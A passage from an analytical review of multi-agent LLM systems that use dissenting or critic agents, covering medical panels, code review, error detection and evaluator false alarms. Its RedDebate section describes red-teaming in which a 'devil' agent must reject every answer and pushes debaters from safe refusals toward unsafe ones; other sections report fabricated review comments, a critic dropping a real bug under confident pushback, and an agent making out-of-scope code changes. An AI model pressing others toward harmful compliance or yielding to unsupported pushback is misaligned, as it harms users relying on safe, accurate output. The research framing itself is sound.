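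An advanced question about a woman with kidney disease who needs a change of treatment illustrates the tone setting. The first team wants to replace one of her drugs. The Catfish Agent takes the role of a nephrologist, chooses a moderate tone and persuades the team to add amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead. The second team returns to replacing the drug, and the Catfish Agent chooses not to intervene. The moderator settles on amlodipine, the correct answer, only after another challenge at the final stage. Because the agent opposed this kind of answer from the first team but not from the second, its own judgment is not a reliable way to decide when it should intervene.

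### How much the dissenter helped

Wang and colleagues tested the system on nine sets of text questions from MedAgentsBench, a benchmark of questions that are difficult for models. With OpenAI's o3-mini as every agent, the system averaged 45.2% accuracy, against 28.0% for o3-mini alone and 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1, the best single model they compared. With GPT-4o it averaged 32.8%, against 18.0% for GPT-4o alone, 20.0% for MedAgents and 16.1% for MDAgents. AFlow, which automatically searches for a good sequence of model calls, came closest at 28.9%. On three sets of questions with images, the system averaged 5.3 points more than MDAgents, but with 50 questions per set, that is eight more correct answers out of 150.

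These comparisons cannot isolate the dissenter's effect, because the systems differ in many other ways. A separate test on MedQA with GPT-4o comes closer, because it changes or removes only the Catfish Agent.

| Version | Accuracy, all questions | Silent intermediate cases | Correct when not silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
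| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| In both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| In both, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

The 14-point gain from the full design is substantial. GPT-4o alone scored 32% on these questions, so the panel without a dissenter added only four points. The evidence for adjusting the tone is weaker because it rests on a five-point gain, and Wang and colleagues report no margin of error.

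The number of intermediate cases also varied from 30 to 43, although the questions were the same. The moderator evidently rated some questions differently from one version to the next, so the difficulty control looks unstable and the last two columns compare somewhat different sets of questions.

### Correct answers the dissenter may have spoiled

Wang and colleagues do not count the cases in which the Catfish Agent turned a correct panel wrong. Their accuracy figures give only the net effect, after subtracting any answers it spoiled from those it corrected. If *a* is the share of answers that are right before the dissenter speaks, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *s* the share of right answers it spoils, then

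change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

Two very different dissenters could produce the 14-point gain on MedQA. The figures below are hypothetical except for the starting accuracy of 36%.

| Dissenter | Change from 36% accuracy | Change from 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 22% of wrong answers, spoils none | +14 points | +2 points |
| Corrects 30% of wrong answers, spoils 15% of right ones | +14 points | −10.5 points |

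The second dissenter would seriously reduce accuracy on routine questions, where the panel starts with many right answers that it could be persuaded to abandon. The published results don't show which of the two dissenters the Catfish Agent resembles. Wang and colleagues could find out by recording each panel's answer before and after the challenge.

They describe one failure in detail, in which the moderator stuck to a wrong answer despite the Catfish Agent's objection. They give no example of the moderator abandoning a right answer, but other experiments suggest this is a real danger. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) altered the conclusion in a message that one agent passed to another. On three sets of questions, making a correct conclusion wrong lowered the receiving agent's accuracy by 36 to 72 points, while correcting a wrong one raised it by 23 to 46. The effect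 of discussion also depends on the model. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) tested four models and found that working in a group increased fabricated content for some and reduced it for one.

### A devil that must always object

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) used a dissenter with no option to stay silent. The study involved red-teaming, which means sending models harmful requests to see whether they comply. After a debater answers, a "devil" agent is prompted to reject the answer "regardless of their correctness" and to keep opposing it even if it improves. An "angel" agent supports the same answer. The debater reads both responses and tries again, for three rounds in total.

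Asad and colleagues compared this with a model answering alone, three peers that read one another's answers, and three peers plus a "Socratic" agent that asks probing questions. An automated classifier labelled each debater's answers safe or unsafe. The figures below are the shares of unsafe answers that three groups of mostly small models gave across all rounds on HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests.

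| Method | Mistral, Llama, Phi | Gemma, Qwen, R1 | Grok, R1, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 38.7% | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Peers | 28.8% | 34.7% | 22.9% |
| Devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Peers and Socratic agent | 21.0% | 28.9% | 20.7% |

The devil and angel always did better than a model answering alone, but they beat ordinary peers in only one of the three groups. On CoSafe, a second set with less direct requests, they came within a point of the peers every time. The devil's own contribution is unknown, because Asad and colleagues never tested the devil without the angel and used one debater in the devil's debates but three in the peer debates.

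They also counted how often debaters switched from a safe answer to an unsafe one, a kind of count missing for the Catfish Agent. The devil and angel caused the most switches. One likely reason is that the safe answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, and an agent ordered to reject a refusal has to push for compliance. A devil that keeps objecting also becomes less useful as the debate succeeds, because more of the answers it rejects are safe.

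### When to speak

Despite the results from these two systems, a dissenter may not need to wait for a trigger. The Socratic agent also speaks after every round except the last, and its groups had the lowest share of unsafe answers throughout. Unlike the devil, it can question an answer without rejecting it. The devil's problem may therefore be the order to reject answers rather than how often it speaks.

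Even that comparison is uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini played the Socratic agent while smaller models played the devil. Asad and colleagues repeated the Socratic debates for Gemma, Qwen and R1 with a small Llama model asking the questions. They emphasise that answers still became safer after the first round. But averaged over the three rounds, about 35% of answers were unsafe, close to the results for peers and for the devil and angel. Much of the Socratic agent's advantage may therefore have come from the stronger model, although one model's first-round answers were much worse than before, which makes the two sets of debates harder to compare.

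Choosing a good trigger for dissent is also difficult. The Catfish Agent is supposed to speak most forcefully when the other agents agree quickly, but agents also agree quickly when a question is easy and they are all right. If agreement usually reflects confidence, as Du and colleagues' results suggest, a dissenter that responds to agreement alone would object most forcefully where it is least likely to be right. The difficulty rating is meant to prevent this, but the moderator that assigns it can be wrong. It rated the pregnancy question basic and then answered it incorrectly at the first attempt.

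Designers can at least make the trigger more explicit. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) prompts an AI facilitator to play devil's advocate when three participants agree rapidly without exploring alternatives. The prompt tells it to hold back if people already disagree, if there is no concrete proposal to challenge, or if it has played devil's advocate within about the last five messages. These conditions are easier to apply than a general judgment that the group needs a challenge, but they cannot distinguish sound agreement from unsound.

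Neither Wang and colleagues nor Asad and colleagues compared a triggered dissenter with an otherwise identical one that always speaks. A fair test would also include a dissenter that speaks at random, as often as the triggered one, to check whether the trigger activates at the right moments. It would count answers changed from wrong to right separately from those changed from right to wrong.

The best choice also depends on what the group is for. Asad and colleagues wanted to provoke unsafe answers so that their system could store lessons from them for later debates. When they ended each debate as soon as every answer in a round was safe, they generated 46% fewer responses but missed failures that would have appeared later. When the system used lessons from these shortened debates, 17.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 16.0% when it used lessons from full debates. Continuing to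 challenge a group that has reached a safe answer makes sense in testing, where nobody acts on the errors this provokes, but in a medical panel such an error could become the diagnosis.

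## A critic of the reviewer in code review

No other agent checked whether the objections of the Catfish Agent, or of the devil in Asad and colleagues' experiments, were sound before they reached the agents that had to act on them. Without such a check in software development, a programmer can break working code while trying to satisfy a mistaken reviewer. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a main agent writes the code, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a critic looks for faults in the review.

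Despite the design's name, none of these agents is told to disagree. The reviewer may approve the code, and the critic may endorse the review. The design also has no arbiter, because the main agent acts on whatever review the other two agree on.

### Two loops and a stopping rule

In the inner loop, the reviewer receives the original request and the code, lists the bugs it finds, and either approves the code or asks for changes. The critic receives the same material along with the review, then points out any flagged bug that is not real and names any real bug the reviewer missed. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer replies with a new one. They continue until they agree or reach the five-round limit.

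The code stays frozen during this exchange. If the main agent could edit the code, it might try to fix something the critic was about to defend, and the reviewer and critic would be arguing about code that no longer existed.

In the outer loop, the main agent corrects the faults listed in the agreed review, and a new inner loop begins on the new version. Under the full protocol, the outer loop ends only when the reviewer finds no faults in its first review and the critic agrees immediately. If the two agents approve the code only after arguing, it still goes back to the main agent. Qiu and Gill reason that code which is ready should look ready to both agents without discussion.

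Under this rule, false alarms lead to unnecessary revisions. Suppose the code is sound, but the reviewer wrongly flags a bug 30% of the time and the critic wrongly objects to 10% of clean reviews. The process then stops at once with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so 37% of sound programs go back for more work. In some of those cases, the critic will have refuted the false alarm, and the main agent will have to revise the code based on a review that lists no faults. A cap on the number of outer rounds limits the repetition but doesn't prevent the unnecessary edits.

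### Writing programs

Qiu and Gill first tested the design on 105 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems. The main agent wrote a Python function, and a program ran it against tests the agents could not see. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Method | Agents | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
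| One agent | 1 | 77% | 81 |
| One agent that criticises and revises its own code | 1 | 77% | 81 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 81 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 79 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 86 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 91 |

These percentages come from the paper's table of results. Its running text gives different figures for MARS.

*MARS*, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled on academic peer review, is the strongest of the rival methods. An author answers a question, several reviewers assess the answer without seeing one another's comments, and a meta-reviewer (an arbiter) accepts the answer or tells the author what to change. On science, general knowledge and arithmetic questions, it was about as accurate as debate among peers and used about half the text. Qiu and Gill adapted it to programming, with three reviewers.

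The two designs differ mainly in how they handle a mistaken reviewer. In MARS, only the meta-reviewer can overrule the reviewer, who never has to defend its view. When Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the reviewers contrasting personas, some of them aggressive, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 1.3 to 4 points for all five models they tested. Aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers, which confused the meta-reviewer and led to needless corrections. A critic that audits the review could in principle catch those mistaken objections before the author sees them.

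Adversarial Review's five-point lead over MARS amounts to five tasks. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if the designs differed on only those five tasks and Adversarial Review won them all. Even then, two equally good designs would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if MARS solved any tasks that Adversarial Review failed, so it is too early to conclude that Adversarial Review's three agents are better than MARS's five.

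The ten-task lead over a single reviewer is less likely to be due to chance. It would be significant at the 5% level even if Adversarial Review had failed five tasks that the single reviewer's group solved, provided it solved 15 that the group failed. This comparison is also more informative because both designs used the same reviewer prompt. Adding a critic of the first reviewer raised the score considerably, while adding a second independent reviewer did not raise it. But the critic also adds rounds of review, and none of the six methods has a reviewer re-read its own review for a similar number of rounds. Some of the gain might therefore have come from a second look by any agent.

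### When the critic made reviews worse

Tests of finished programs don't measure the quality of the reviews, so Qiu and Gill used pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that other developers review before accepting. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 pull requests from open-source projects, along with the human reviewers' comments. An agent reviews each change, and a language model judges the agent's comments by comparing them with the human ones. Qiu and Gill ran their methods on 100 pull requests. No agent revised the code, so the agreed review was the final product.

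They scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and detection rate in a single number. With *P* for precision (here, the share of the agent's comments that match a human one) and *D* for the detection rate (the share of the human reviewers' issues that the agent finds),

F1 = 2*PD* / (*P* + *D*).

F1 is 1 for a perfect review and low if either *P* or *D* is low. If humans raised three issues and an agent writes five comments, one of which matches a human issue, then *P* is 1/5, *D* is 1/3 and F1 is 0.25.

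The first version of Adversarial Review scored 0.457, below a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503). The critic had made the reviews worse, although it had helped the main agent write better programs.

These results can be reconciled. A false comment to an agent writing a program does harm only if it leads the agent to break something, whereas every false comment directly makes the review worse when the review is the product. But Qiu and Gill also read the exchanges and found two ways the critic had failed at its job.

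In the first case, the reviewer found one real bug and added a few hedged concerns. The critic should have asked what supported those concerns, but it confirmed them all and added speculation of its own. The judge classed three of the five comments in the final review as fabricated, meaning they made false claims about the code or referred to code that isn't there. The review's F1 was 0.250.

In the second case, the reviewer wanted to approve the change, but the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic conceded. The final review omitted the bug and scored 0.286. MARS, whose reviewers do not communicate and so cannot talk each other out of a correct finding, scored 0.667 on the same pull request.

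One critic let false comments through and the other withdrew a true one. In both cases, the two agents reached an agreement that nothing in the code supported, which Qiu and Gill call false consensus. The protocol encourages this because the exchange ends as soon as the critic agrees, whether it endorses everything or gives up.

Two cases are too few to show how many of the 100 reviews went wrong in these ways. False comments are also not unique to pairs of agents. Kumar tested eight models and found that, on average, 19% to 42% of their comments were fabricated, depending on the model. Annotators for *CodeReviewBench* (2026) judged that only 91 of 150 comments from review bots identified real issues. The second failure is harder to blame on the model alone, because the critic had already found the bug. The conversation led it to drop the bug, much as Yao and colleagues' more agreeable debaters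 gave up correct answers.

### Disagreement that must cite code

Qiu and Gill fixed the design by changing only the prompts. The critic, which could previously agree or disagree, now chooses from three verdicts, each of which requires a different response from the reviewer.

| Critic's verdict | When to use it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every flagged bug is real and none is missing | Keep every flag unchanged |
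| Disagree, with evidence | Code in the pull request contradicts a flag | Revise the flag or drop it |
| Disagree, with a concern | A flag is plausible but unsupported | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the flag, or cite code that refutes it and drop the flag |

The third verdict, which lets the critic ask for proof, is the important addition. A critic that doubts a flag often cannot disprove it, and the old prompt made it choose between endorsing the flag and calling it wrong. The reviewer may not switch to approval just because the critic called a flag speculative. The prompts also forbid the critic to suppress a finding by raising a mere concern.

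This turns an argument about who sounds more confident into a question about the code that either agent can check. *Not Just RLHF* found that a dissenter could sway models almost as well by stating an answer as by arguing for it, which is a good reason to make agents show their evidence.

The new prompt still has gaps. If the critic names a bug that the reviewer missed, the reviewer must include it, whatever the verdict. With this rule, the reviewer would have reported the real bug in the second case. But in the first case the critic's additions were part of the problem, and the prompt gives the reviewer no clear way to refuse them. The critic also has to pick a single verdict for the whole review, even when it can refute one flag and only doubts another.

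More seriously, the rule requires evidence only after an agent disagrees. If the reviewer flags a bug that does not exist and the critic makes the same mistake, the false flag stands. This is a real danger when both agents are copies of one model. The new prompts protect much better against an agent giving in during an argument than against both agents being wrong from the start.

With the new prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest score of any method. If the overall score is an average across pull requests, that gain is equivalent to raising about 20 of the 100 reviews from the score of the second case, a failure (0.286), to that of the MARS review (0.667). The lead over two independent reviewers is equivalent to raising about eight reviews by the same amount. Both differences are large enough to be interesting, but their meaning depends on the answer key and on how Qiu and Gill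 arrived at the new prompts.

### How far to trust the F1 scores

Human reviewers don't mention every fault in a pull request, so an answer key made from their comments is incomplete. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on another set of 200 pull requests. The original reviews contained 391 issues. Six language models proposed more, and experienced software engineers checked the proposals and accepted 1,114. By that count, the human comments covered only 26% of the known issues. An agent that found one of the others would have received no credit under a key based on human comments alone.

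This is a particular problem for a critic whose job includes finding what the reviewer missed, because the more it succeeds, the more comments it may add that no human made. Some of the first version's poor score could therefore be a penalty for correct findings, as Qiu and Gill acknowledge. Such a penalty is unlikely to explain the first case, because Kumar's rubric has a separate label, "plausible", for correct comments that are missing from the key. "Fabricated" means that the judge thought the comment was false. But Kumar compared the judge's labels with independent ones on just 30 comments, and five differed.

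The scores also seem to depend heavily on how a judge matches comments. The best model in Kumar's tests detected 31% of the issues that humans had raised, which would limit its F1 to 0.48 even with perfect precision, yet Qiu and Gill's single reviewer scored 0.495. Kumar did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the later Sonnet 4.6 detected 30% at best. Qiu and Gill probably accepted looser matches or showed their reviewers more of the code. Their scores can still be used to rank the methods they tested, but an F1 of 0.533 does not mean that the design finds half of the issues a human reviewer would.

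F1 can also hide large differences in behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change without further context from the project, it found 43% of the known issues, but only 9% of its comments were right. When it worked as an agent that could explore the project, it found 10% of the issues, and 40% of its comments were right. The F1 scores were similar, at 0.14 and 0.16, but a developer would find the two reviewers very different to work with. Similarly, the rise to 0.533 could come from fewer fabricated comments, more real bugs found, or both, and F1 alone doesn't show which.

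Another limitation is that Kumar chose only pull requests with at least two substantial human comments. There was always something to say about them, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a design objects to a change that needs no objections. A user would very much want to know this when using the strict stopping rule.

The new prompts may also have had an unfair advantage. Qiu and Gill found the two failures in SWE-PRBench reviews, rewrote the prompts to prevent them and scored the result on SWE-PRBench again. The revised prompts were therefore probably tested on some of the pull requests that had inspired the revision, which would tend to raise their scores. The concern is smaller because Qiu and Gill made only one revision and the rule about evidence is general. Testing the prompts on the other 250 pull requests in Kumar's collection would be a straightforward check.

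### Repairing real projects

The last experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent has to find the cause and change the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Qiu and Gill ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with written instructions for each method. The agent decided when to call the reviewer and the critic. They used the original two verdicts, not the new three.

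| Method | Pass rate | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.6% | 358 |
| MARS | 72.6% | 363 |
| Adversarial Review | 75.2% | 376 |

Adversarial Review came first again, but its leads of 2.6 and 3.6 points are close to what chance can produce. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several programming agents ten times each on these 500 issues. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. They warn that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. Their agents used other models, so the range for Claude Code could be narrower or wider. Qiu and Gill estimated that a full run would take more than 300 hours per method, which makes repetition difficult, but one score per method is not enough to settle a difference this small.

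Even if the lead is real, some of it might have come from planning rather than from the critic. The instructions for Adversarial Review required the agent to write a plan, which the reviewer and critic examined before the agent changed the code. The plan had to identify the root cause, explain how the proposed change addressed it, and consider alternatives. Neither MARS nor the single agent had this step.

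One of Qiu and Gill's examples illustrates the difficulty. In Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, clearing a chart's axes also erased settings that hid some of its labels. The single agent and MARS wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines that restored the settings afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. Adversarial Review changed the code that erased the settings, in about 20 lines, and passed. Its reviewer had initially made the same mistake as the other two methods, and the critic corrected it. This is good evidence that a critic can help, but the agents had also been told to look for the root cause.

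Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as much text as the single agent, and Qiu and Gill did not test what the single agent could do with a similar amount. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, one agent repaired 63.5% of the issues on an average attempt, and 76.2% when a success in any of five attempts counted. Getting that whole gain requires a reliable way to pick the successful attempt, but making several attempts and choosing between them well would be a natural alternative to several rounds of review.

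A much smaller experiment found no benefit from review. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) had models from different providers review and adjudicate repairs to 12 GitHub issues. Of 40 completed attempts, four passed the hidden tests before the review, and the same four passed after it. With only 12 issues and so few successes, the experiment is weak evidence about review in general, but it shows that an elaborate review can leave test results unchanged.

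Adversarial Review could also make a repair fail. In another issue, the task was to add an option for writing tables in a particular text format in Astropy, an astronomy library. The single agent added it in 24 lines and passed. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user read such a table separately, and the critic did not object. The main agent then removed an existing setting and added a new reading function, and its 32-line patch failed. Qiu and Gill consider these changes outside the scope of the issue.

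The rule about citing evidence might not have prevented this, because the reviewer could have pointed to the code that reads tables and shown that its worry was reasonable. The critic needed to ask whether the issue called for that change. The main agent already had instructions to fix only the issue described, but they were not enough. Qiu and Gill suggest using a critic that explicitly checks scope, and reserving the whole procedure for when the main agent is uncertain or the code is especially risky to change.

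## Detection rates and false alarms on errors known in advance

Qiu and Gill scored their reviews against comments by human reviewers, who miss many faults. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors or running tests that expose them, because they then know which outputs are faulty. Some researchers who use these methods do not count false alarms.

### Contradictions planted in documentation

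Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, built a test called Contradiction Audit from the documentation of 16 open-source software projects. For each project, GPT-5.6 chose 20 pairs of passages on the same subject and rewrote one passage in each pair to contradict the other. In the Docker documentation, for example, one passage says an installer shrank files from 960 MB to 400 MB, while the edited passage gives the new size as 720 MB. An edit stayed in the test only if four separate runs of GPT-5.6 all judged that it read naturally and created a real conflict.

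Qi and colleagues then mixed these 40 passages with unrelated ones. Each collection had 160 passages when the agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 320 when they ran on the stronger Claude-5-Sonnet. The agents could open any passage or search for an exact phrase, and they had to list the pairs of passages that contradicted each other. The results for Qwen3.5-9B include the following.

| Method | What agents read of one another's work | Agents | Contradictions found |
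|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Nothing | 4 | 8.1% |
| Debate among peers | Everything | Up to 128 | Never above 7% |
| DeLM | One record that all agents share | Up to 128 | Never above 7% |
| ScaleMAS | Search results from a shared store | 1 | 4.1% |
| ScaleMAS | Search results from a shared store | 4 | 10.0% |
| ScaleMAS | Search results from a shared store | 16 | 29.4% |
| ScaleMAS | Search results from a shared store | 128 | 50.9% |

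ScaleMAS is Qi and colleagues' own system. Its agents publish short notes on what they have read, and a search of these notes returns at most eight, ranking those cited by other notes higher. Using Claude-5-Sonnet, it found 10.6% of the contradictions with one agent and 57.5% with eight. Another method, AOrchestra, has a coordinator that divides the work among other agents. The coordinator is the only special role in any of the methods, so none has a challenger or a critic.

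The test is hard because neither passage in a pair looks wrong by itself, and half the pairs span two files. In the Docker case, one agent noted the 400 MB figure at step 2. Another read the edited passage at step 218, searched the store for that passage's wording, found the note and reported the contradiction. An agent working alone missed it. The main difficulty seems to be getting both halves of a contradiction to the same agent, and an instruction to object doesn't help an agent that has read only one half. A critic might still help check the pairs that others report, but this experiment didn't test one.

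It also didn't count false alarms, so wrong pairs didn't lower the score. A reported pair counted as a hit if it included the edited passage, even if the other passage was the wrong one. An agent could therefore sort the 160 passages into 80 arbitrary pairs, report them all and score 100%, although at least 60 of the pairs would be wrong.

Large groups benefit most from this rule because a contradiction counts as found if any agent reports it. If each of 128 agents submitted just one random pair, the group would on average "find" 80% of the contradictions:

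1 − (1 − 2/160)^128 ≈ 0.80.

The agents in the peer debates evidently were not guessing on that scale, or they would have scored far more than 7%. Guessing is probably not the main reason for ScaleMAS's success either, because its agents had to quote the conflicting text from both passages to publish a contradiction, and the system rejected any quotation that did not match. But two accurately quoted passages can differ without contradicting each other. The number of pairs each method submitted would show how many false reports accompanied the 50.9%.

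### Conflicts in the structure of code

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) studied conflicts that nobody expresses. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of the methods in a Python class, a unit of code whose methods share data. Neither agent saw the other's code or the part of the class that sets up the shared data. One agent had instructions to store everything as lists, and the other had instructions to use dictionaries, which store each value under a key. Each half could be reasonable by itself and still fail when a program merged the two.

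A detector then looked for conflicts without calling a language model, by comparing structural features of the two halves, such as the data types and shared variables they used. Chacón Sartori ran 51 tasks at four levels of detail, from a full specification to bare method signatures (method names and inputs). A merge counted as failed if it passed fewer than half of its tests, and as flagged if the detector found at least one conflict. The false-alarm rates below were calculated from the published counts.

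| Specification | Failed merges | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18 of 51 | 55.6% | 13 of 33 (39%) | 43.5% |
| Without worked examples | 28 of 51 | 57.1% | 7 of 23 (30%) | 69.6% |
| Simplified | 35 of 51 | 65.7% | 5 of 16 (31%) | 82.1% |
| Signatures only | 43 of 51 | 67.4% | 1 of 8 (13%) | 96.7% |
| All levels | 124 of 204 | 62.9% | 26 of 80 (33%) | 75.0% |

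Chacón Sartori emphasises that precision rises to 96.7% when the specification is weakest, and concludes that the detector is most reliable where users need it most. Most of that rise occurs because more merges fail. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as under the full specification, the detector's precision on bare signatures would still have been 88%, and flagging every merge would have given 84%. The detector also seems to have improved, but eight sound merges are too few to measure a false-alarm rate accurately.

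The detector misses conflicts of meaning. If both agents use dictionaries but one stores a value under "id" and the other looks for it under "user_id", the structures match but the merged code fails. Some of the 46 failed merges that it missed may contain no conflict, because a method can also fail from an ordinary bug. The false alarms usually involve a real but harmless difference, such as two ways of storing data that both work with the rest of the class. A critic that understood the code might miss fewer conflicts and raise fewer false alarms, but Chacón Sartori did not include one.

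Reporting the conflicts did not help fix them. In a second experiment on 53 tasks, another agent tried to combine the two halves into working code. When the agent had only the signatures, its code passed 52.7% of the tests with or without a conflict report. When it had the full specification, its code passed 88.9% without a report and 82.3% with one. The specification shows which half to change, whereas a conflict report shows only that the halves clash. A critic would have the same limitation if it pointed out a conflict without giving the evidence needed to settle it.

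### Faulty database queries and correct ones

For *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) wrote 90 queries for a database of films, actors and critics, put a fault in 75 of them and left the other 15 correct. Some faults were absurd, such as a relationship in which an actor "EATS" a film. Others were easier to miss, such as a reversed relationship in which the film acts in the person. The researchers asked each model, working alone and with no assigned role, to explain the query and flag any errors. Their prompt specifically mentioned reversed relationships and badly formed names.

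| Model | Faulty queries flagged | Correct queries flagged | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 query in 20 were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 51 of 75 (68%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 88% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 of 75 (85%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 93% | 12% |
| o1-preview | 66 of 75 (88%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 99% | 41% |
| o3-mini | 58 of 75 (77%) | 0 of 15 | 100% | Unclear |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 67 of 75 (89%) | 0 of 15 | 100% | Unclear |

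The two precision columns are calculated from the counts. Precision in the test is high for every model because five out of six queries were faulty. If only one query in 20 were faulty and the false-alarm rates stayed the same, nearly nine in ten of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flags would be wrong, although its detection rate is only three percentage points below o1-preview's.

A model can have a high detection rate without many false alarms. On both measures, the DeepSeek reasoner model did best and DeepSeek-R1 70B did worst. But Pusch and colleagues tested the models on only 15 correct queries and found no statistically significant differences between their false-alarm rates. Even a model that flagged none of the 15 could have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 20%. If so, fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct at the lower fault rate. All five models are also well behind those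 of late 2026, so the figures are more useful for showing how to interpret detection and false-alarm rates than for choosing a model.

The detection rate also depends on which errors the researchers plant. All five models caught the absurd relationship names. When a query omitted an item's type and gave it a misleading name, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 79% of the errors and no other model caught more than half. A different mix of errors could have changed the models' ranking.

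None of these tests used an adversarial role. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing several prompts for critics that looked for wrong labels. GPT-4o labelled images, texts and questions about medical scans from six collections that already had human labels. Critics then estimated the probability that each label was wrong. The "devil's advocate" prompt showed the critic GPT-4o's reasoning and asked for a critical assessment. A plainer prompt, which showed only the item and its label and asked the critic to reason step by step, gave the best results on four of the six collections.

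Lin and colleagues scored the critics by how efficiently people could correct the labels by checking the most suspicious ones first. False alarms lower this score by wasting checks, but the score does not measure them separately. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial wording, because only the devil's advocate saw GPT-4o's reasoning, which may have swayed it. The devil's advocate could also give a low probability of error, which makes it a critic and not a challenger. Still, anyone planning to tell a critic to be adversarial should first test whether a neutral request to check the work does just as well.

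### When real failures are rare

Faults in a finished product can be much rarer than one in 20. Suppose one output in 1,000 is faulty, and an evaluator catches every fault but flags 1% of sound outputs. Among 1,000 outputs, it raises one true flag and about ten false ones (999 × 0.01), so its precision is about 9%. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its flags to be right.

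A false-alarm rate that low is also hard to measure. If a critic flags none of *n* sound outputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes around 3,000 sound outputs with no false alarms. Pusch and colleagues had 15 sound outputs, and Chacón Sartori had 80.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluators used at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. Each evaluator is a language model that checks outputs for one kind of failure, such as false claims or unearned praise. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 flags, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could have been wrong too, but the company's staff were clearly spending much of their time on flags that did not hold up. One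 upgrade to the underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the outputs had not become less accurate.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. They chose a model separately for each evaluator. They rewrote many of the instructions so that an evaluator would flag only clear, serious failures and would judge the response as a whole instead of failing it for one checklist item. For most evaluators, they also ran the same model several times and raised a flag only if every run agreed.

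Flagging an output only when several runs agree that it is faulty can help a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a single run flags 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. If three runs made their mistakes independently, all three would flag 73% of faulty outputs (0.9³) but only 0.1% of sound ones (0.1³). With one faulty output in 1,000, precision would rise from about 1% to 42%. But runs of the same model are not independent. If the model misreads an instruction the same way every time, every run will raise the same false alarm.

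On 2,482 artificial test cases, the original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right (0.6%). The revised evaluators raised 88, of which 43 were right (48.9%). The difference is so large that the revision almost certainly made the flags more accurate, but the exact figures are less reliable. The team reviewed the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, and it chose the new settings using the same test cases. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether 20 of the 88 flags, all from one evaluator, were false.

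Fewer flags could have meant more missed failures, so Rohlfs and colleagues also wrote 570 cases with severe, unmistakable faults. The revised evaluators caught all of them. This is reassuring for severe failures but not for milder ones, because the new instructions tell many evaluators to let doubtful cases pass. The team did not measure how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss. A company might reasonably accept those misses to save its staff's time, but the same settings would be a poor choice for a system that must block harmful messages immediately.

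### CriticGPT

OpenAI had built an adjustable version of this compromise two years earlier with CriticGPT, a model that criticized ChatGPT's code to help the human trainers who rated it. AIwire (2024) reported that people trained CriticGPT by inserting bugs into the code and then giving feedback on those bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT invented fewer problems and made fewer trivial complaints. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

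*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how OpenAI controlled the number of complaints. For each piece of code, CriticGPT produced 28 candidate criticisms, each highlighting passages it considered faulty. A separate reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scored them. The system then picked the candidate with the highest total:

total = reward score + *λ* × number of highlights,

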